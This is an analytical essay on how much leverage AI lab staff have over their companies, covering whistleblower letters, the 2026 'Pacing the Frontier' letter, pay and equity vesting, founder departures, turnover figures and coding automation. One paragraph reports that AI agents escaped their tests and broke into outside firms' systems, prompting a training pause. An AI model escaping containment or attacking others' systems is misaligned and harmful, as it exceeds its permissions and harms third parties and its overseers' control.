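- create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
- let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish anyone who reveals confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

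The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He said this could be dangerous and would damage the trust that allowed them to speak freely about risks. A company that expected leaks might also tell its safety researchers less. In its response to the letter, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" but did not accept any of the requests. That October it published a policy for staff who raise concerns, but the letter may not have been the reason.

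Six of the 13 signed anonymously, as The Hill noted, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's dismissal may help explain their caution. He says OpenAI warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information, and it has denied firing him for raising security concerns. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter.

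### Letters that executives also sign

The largest staff letter of 2026 is weak evidence that staff put pressure on managers, because many managers signed it. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. It had 1,134 signatures that day, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The count later rose to 1,324. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

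The signatories wanted the government to make a coordinated slowdown possible, since no company could stop alone under "intense competitive pressure". They did not ask any lab to slow down immediately, so executives could sign without giving anything up. Executives may even have benefited, because a government is more likely to believe a thousand engineers than a chief executive who might have commercial reasons for wanting new rules.

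Fortune (2026) traces the letter to incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests or attacked outside companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of at least two firms, and Altman said this had forced the company to pause training. The break-ins explain the pause better than anything staff had signed, though employees may have argued for a pause internally.

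In September Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, resigned from Anthropic four months after joining from OpenAI. His post warning that AI could cause human extinction drew enormous public attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #81* that chief executives of leading labs called for a slowdown in the following days. But Anthropic had proposed a coordinated pause in June, and OpenAI's Altman had spoken of slowing development in July, so neither company had to change its position because of Coxon.

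His resignation was also unusual because senior people who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Staff can evidently express such views at Anthropic without leaving, but they have had less visible success in getting the company to act on them. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks (*‘They’re playing with our lives’*, The Straits Times, 2026).

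Former employees of three labs similarly told New York Magazine that leaders listened carefully and promised changes but did not make them, according to a Chinese digest of the interviews (不懂经, 2026, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*). Kokotajlo said much the same about Altman in 2024. People who quit in frustration tend to remember broken promises, so these eight interviews cannot show how often leaders keep their word.

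### What labs pay to keep people

Labs have given way much more readily on pay. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior recruits could expect such sums, but it did hire a group of OpenAI researchers that summer, including Shengjia Zhao, whom it made chief scientist.

OpenAI soon improved its own terms. In August 2025 it reportedly gave about a thousand researchers and engineers special bonuses, paid over two years and worth up to several million dollars for the most sought-after. In October staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, but many employees evidently kept their shares because they expected them to rise. In December OpenAI stopped requiring recruits to stay six months before any of their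 equity vested. Twenty months earlier, it had fired Aschenbrenner shortly before equity worth almost $1 million was due to vest.

Bonuses paid over two years reduce employees' leverage by making it more expensive to leave. A tender offer increases it by making leaving easier, because employees who have already sold some of their shares can afford to lose the rest. Rajan and Zingales recommended slow vesting to hold a team together, but competition for staff has led OpenAI to speed up vesting, which suggests that recruits are now in a strong position.

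High pay doesn't show that researchers influence what a lab does. A researcher can negotiate a raise alone and keep all of it, but if they use that bargaining power to delay an unsafe model, everyone shares the benefit, including colleagues who risked nothing. Most people will therefore bargain for money first. A lab may also find it cheaper to pay someone an extra $5 million than to postpone a product.

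Google's experience suggests that even very large payments keep people only for a while. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot company, and bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had left Google three years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he was leaving again. The payment also covered technology and other staff, so it doesn't measure how much Google valued him.

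### Founders who leave their own companies

Competitors have also hired the founders of new labs. Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. Her co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, according to Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders*. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and after Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder Daniel Gross.

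Founders can afford to leave partly because of their vesting terms. Axios found that many AI founders now own 25% of their shares from the start and 40% within a year. Under the usual four-year schedule for start-up employees, someone who leaves after a year keeps 25% and someone who leaves earlier keeps nothing. A founder with a full allocation worth $500 million who left after a year would keep at least $200 million under the new terms, compared with $125 million under the usual ones. Tulloch's terms are not public.

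Investors could ask for slower vesting, or for a "key-man" clause that lets them withdraw money if a named person leaves. Few have done so, since a founder who dislikes the terms can usually find another investor. In March 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $30 billion when it had about 20 employees and no revenue. They were paying mostly for Sutskever's reputation, which gave him a very strong bargaining position.

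Founders still need other companies' chips. Safe Superintelligence uses Google's TPUs, and in July 2026 Nvidia agreed to expand the startup's compute about tenfold and planned to invest $5 billion in it. When Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left to found a company in August 2026, Google said it would invest in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

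### Data on turnover

The best-known figures on turnover come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which analysed public career profiles for a 2025 report. It estimated how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining:

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. This is partly because OpenAI was larger. If it had four times as many engineers and people at both companies were equally likely to switch, four would leave OpenAI for each one who left Anthropic. The remaining gap suggests that engineers preferred Anthropic, but the company's fast-growing equity and heavy hiring may also explain it.

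These figures have serious limits. People update their profiles late or not at all, and profiles don't show whether someone resigned or was fired. The two-year measure covers only people hired by early 2023, when the labs were much smaller, and the report appeared before Meta's recruitment drive in the summer of 2025. The figures also don't include reasons for leaving, so a lab that lost 20% of its recruits to better offers would have the same result as one that lost 20% over a dispute about safety.

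### Does equity make staff favour profit?

The Harvard chapter on amoral drift predicts that staff with large shareholdings will push a lab towards profit. In most public disputes since 2023, staff have pushed against it. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his wealth, and Aschenbrenner turned down equity OpenAI offered in return for signing its exit documents. Signatories of the 2026 letters opposed profitable government contracts or supported a way to slow development. No comparable letter since November 2023 has called for a lab to launch faster or spend less on safety.

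But staff who are content with a profitable plan have no reason to write a letter about it. Those who protest are a small minority, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up equity. At Google, the military contract was also too small to noticeably affect the value of staff's shares, so they could oppose it without losing money. The theory predicts trouble mainly where a safety measure would significantly lower the value of the shares, and few known disputes were of that kind.

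The evidence better fits a weaker version of the theory, in which equity need not change what staff believe but makes them likelier to lose money if they act on it. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, people risked losing their savings if they spoke out. Many employees presumably signed and said nothing, though nobody has published the number. After OpenAI changed its policy, staff who left still gave up their unvested shares, which is a strong reason to wait for the next vesting date before objecting.

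Some researchers also leave with enough money to stop worrying about pay. They can found an organisation that audits labs, as some former employees have, or spend years criticising their old employer. Large shareholdings may therefore make staff more cautious while they work at a lab but bolder after they sell their shares.

### If AI does the work

Staff would lose much of their leverage if a lab could operate without them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent thought AI had increased their output about fourfold.

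None of these figures measures how many people Anthropic could lose. Writing more code does not necessarily mean making more progress, and people judge their own productivity poorly. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the fourfold estimate is still self-reported.

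Google DeepMind was more cautious in its October 2026 report. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant acceleration in its overall progress. These findings show that Google still needs people, but not how many. Steering a change might take weeks of expert thought or a single sentence. If one engineer can direct fifty changes a day, a lab might survive losing most of its engineers even though most changes still need a human.

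The effect of higher productivity on staff leverage also depends on how much work the lab wants done. If each of a lab's 1,000 engineers becomes four times as productive, the lab needs only 250 of them to match its previous output and can ignore a threat by the other 750 to leave. If it wants four times as much output, it still needs all 1,000, and it loses four times as much work as before with each departure.

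So far the labs' behavior has been closer to the second case. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce, to about 8,000, by the end of the year. Departures also still seem to hurt the labs. Google lost several top researchers in the months when its Gemini 3.5 Pro model fell behind schedule, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), though the delays may have caused some of the departures.

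Automation probably weakens the leverage of ordinary engineers first. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May that shrinking headcounts across the industry had already made it harder to mount the kind of protest that ended Maven. Even if AI doesn't end up replacing engineers, managers who expect to need fewer people next year will worry less about who resigns this year, and employees who expect the same will be less willing to threaten to quit. Any remaining leverage may belong mainly to the few, much richer people who choose research directions.

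### Threats made in private

A senior researcher can privately threaten to resign. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, hoped Dean would do this over the Pentagon contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he writes that more than 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to fight, and that Dean agreed to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner thought Dean was so important that Google would have imposed limits or dropped the deal to keep him.

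Google signed the contract with limits that Turner considered even weaker than OpenAI's, and Turner resigned. It is not publicly known whether Dean made the threat. He left a few months later to found his company, after Pichai tried in several meetings to persuade him and his colleagues to stay. Turner acknowledges that no public information connects his departure with the contract. But the meetings show that Google badly wanted to keep Dean, so Google would have taken a threat from him seriously.

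If Dean had made the threat and succeeded, Google might have announced a contract with stricter terms, and outsiders would have credited its lawyers. Public protests often begin after private persuasion has failed, so the known cases probably make senior staff look less influential than they are. Failed private threats are also missing from the public record, because an employee who backs down and stays has little reason to mention the threat.
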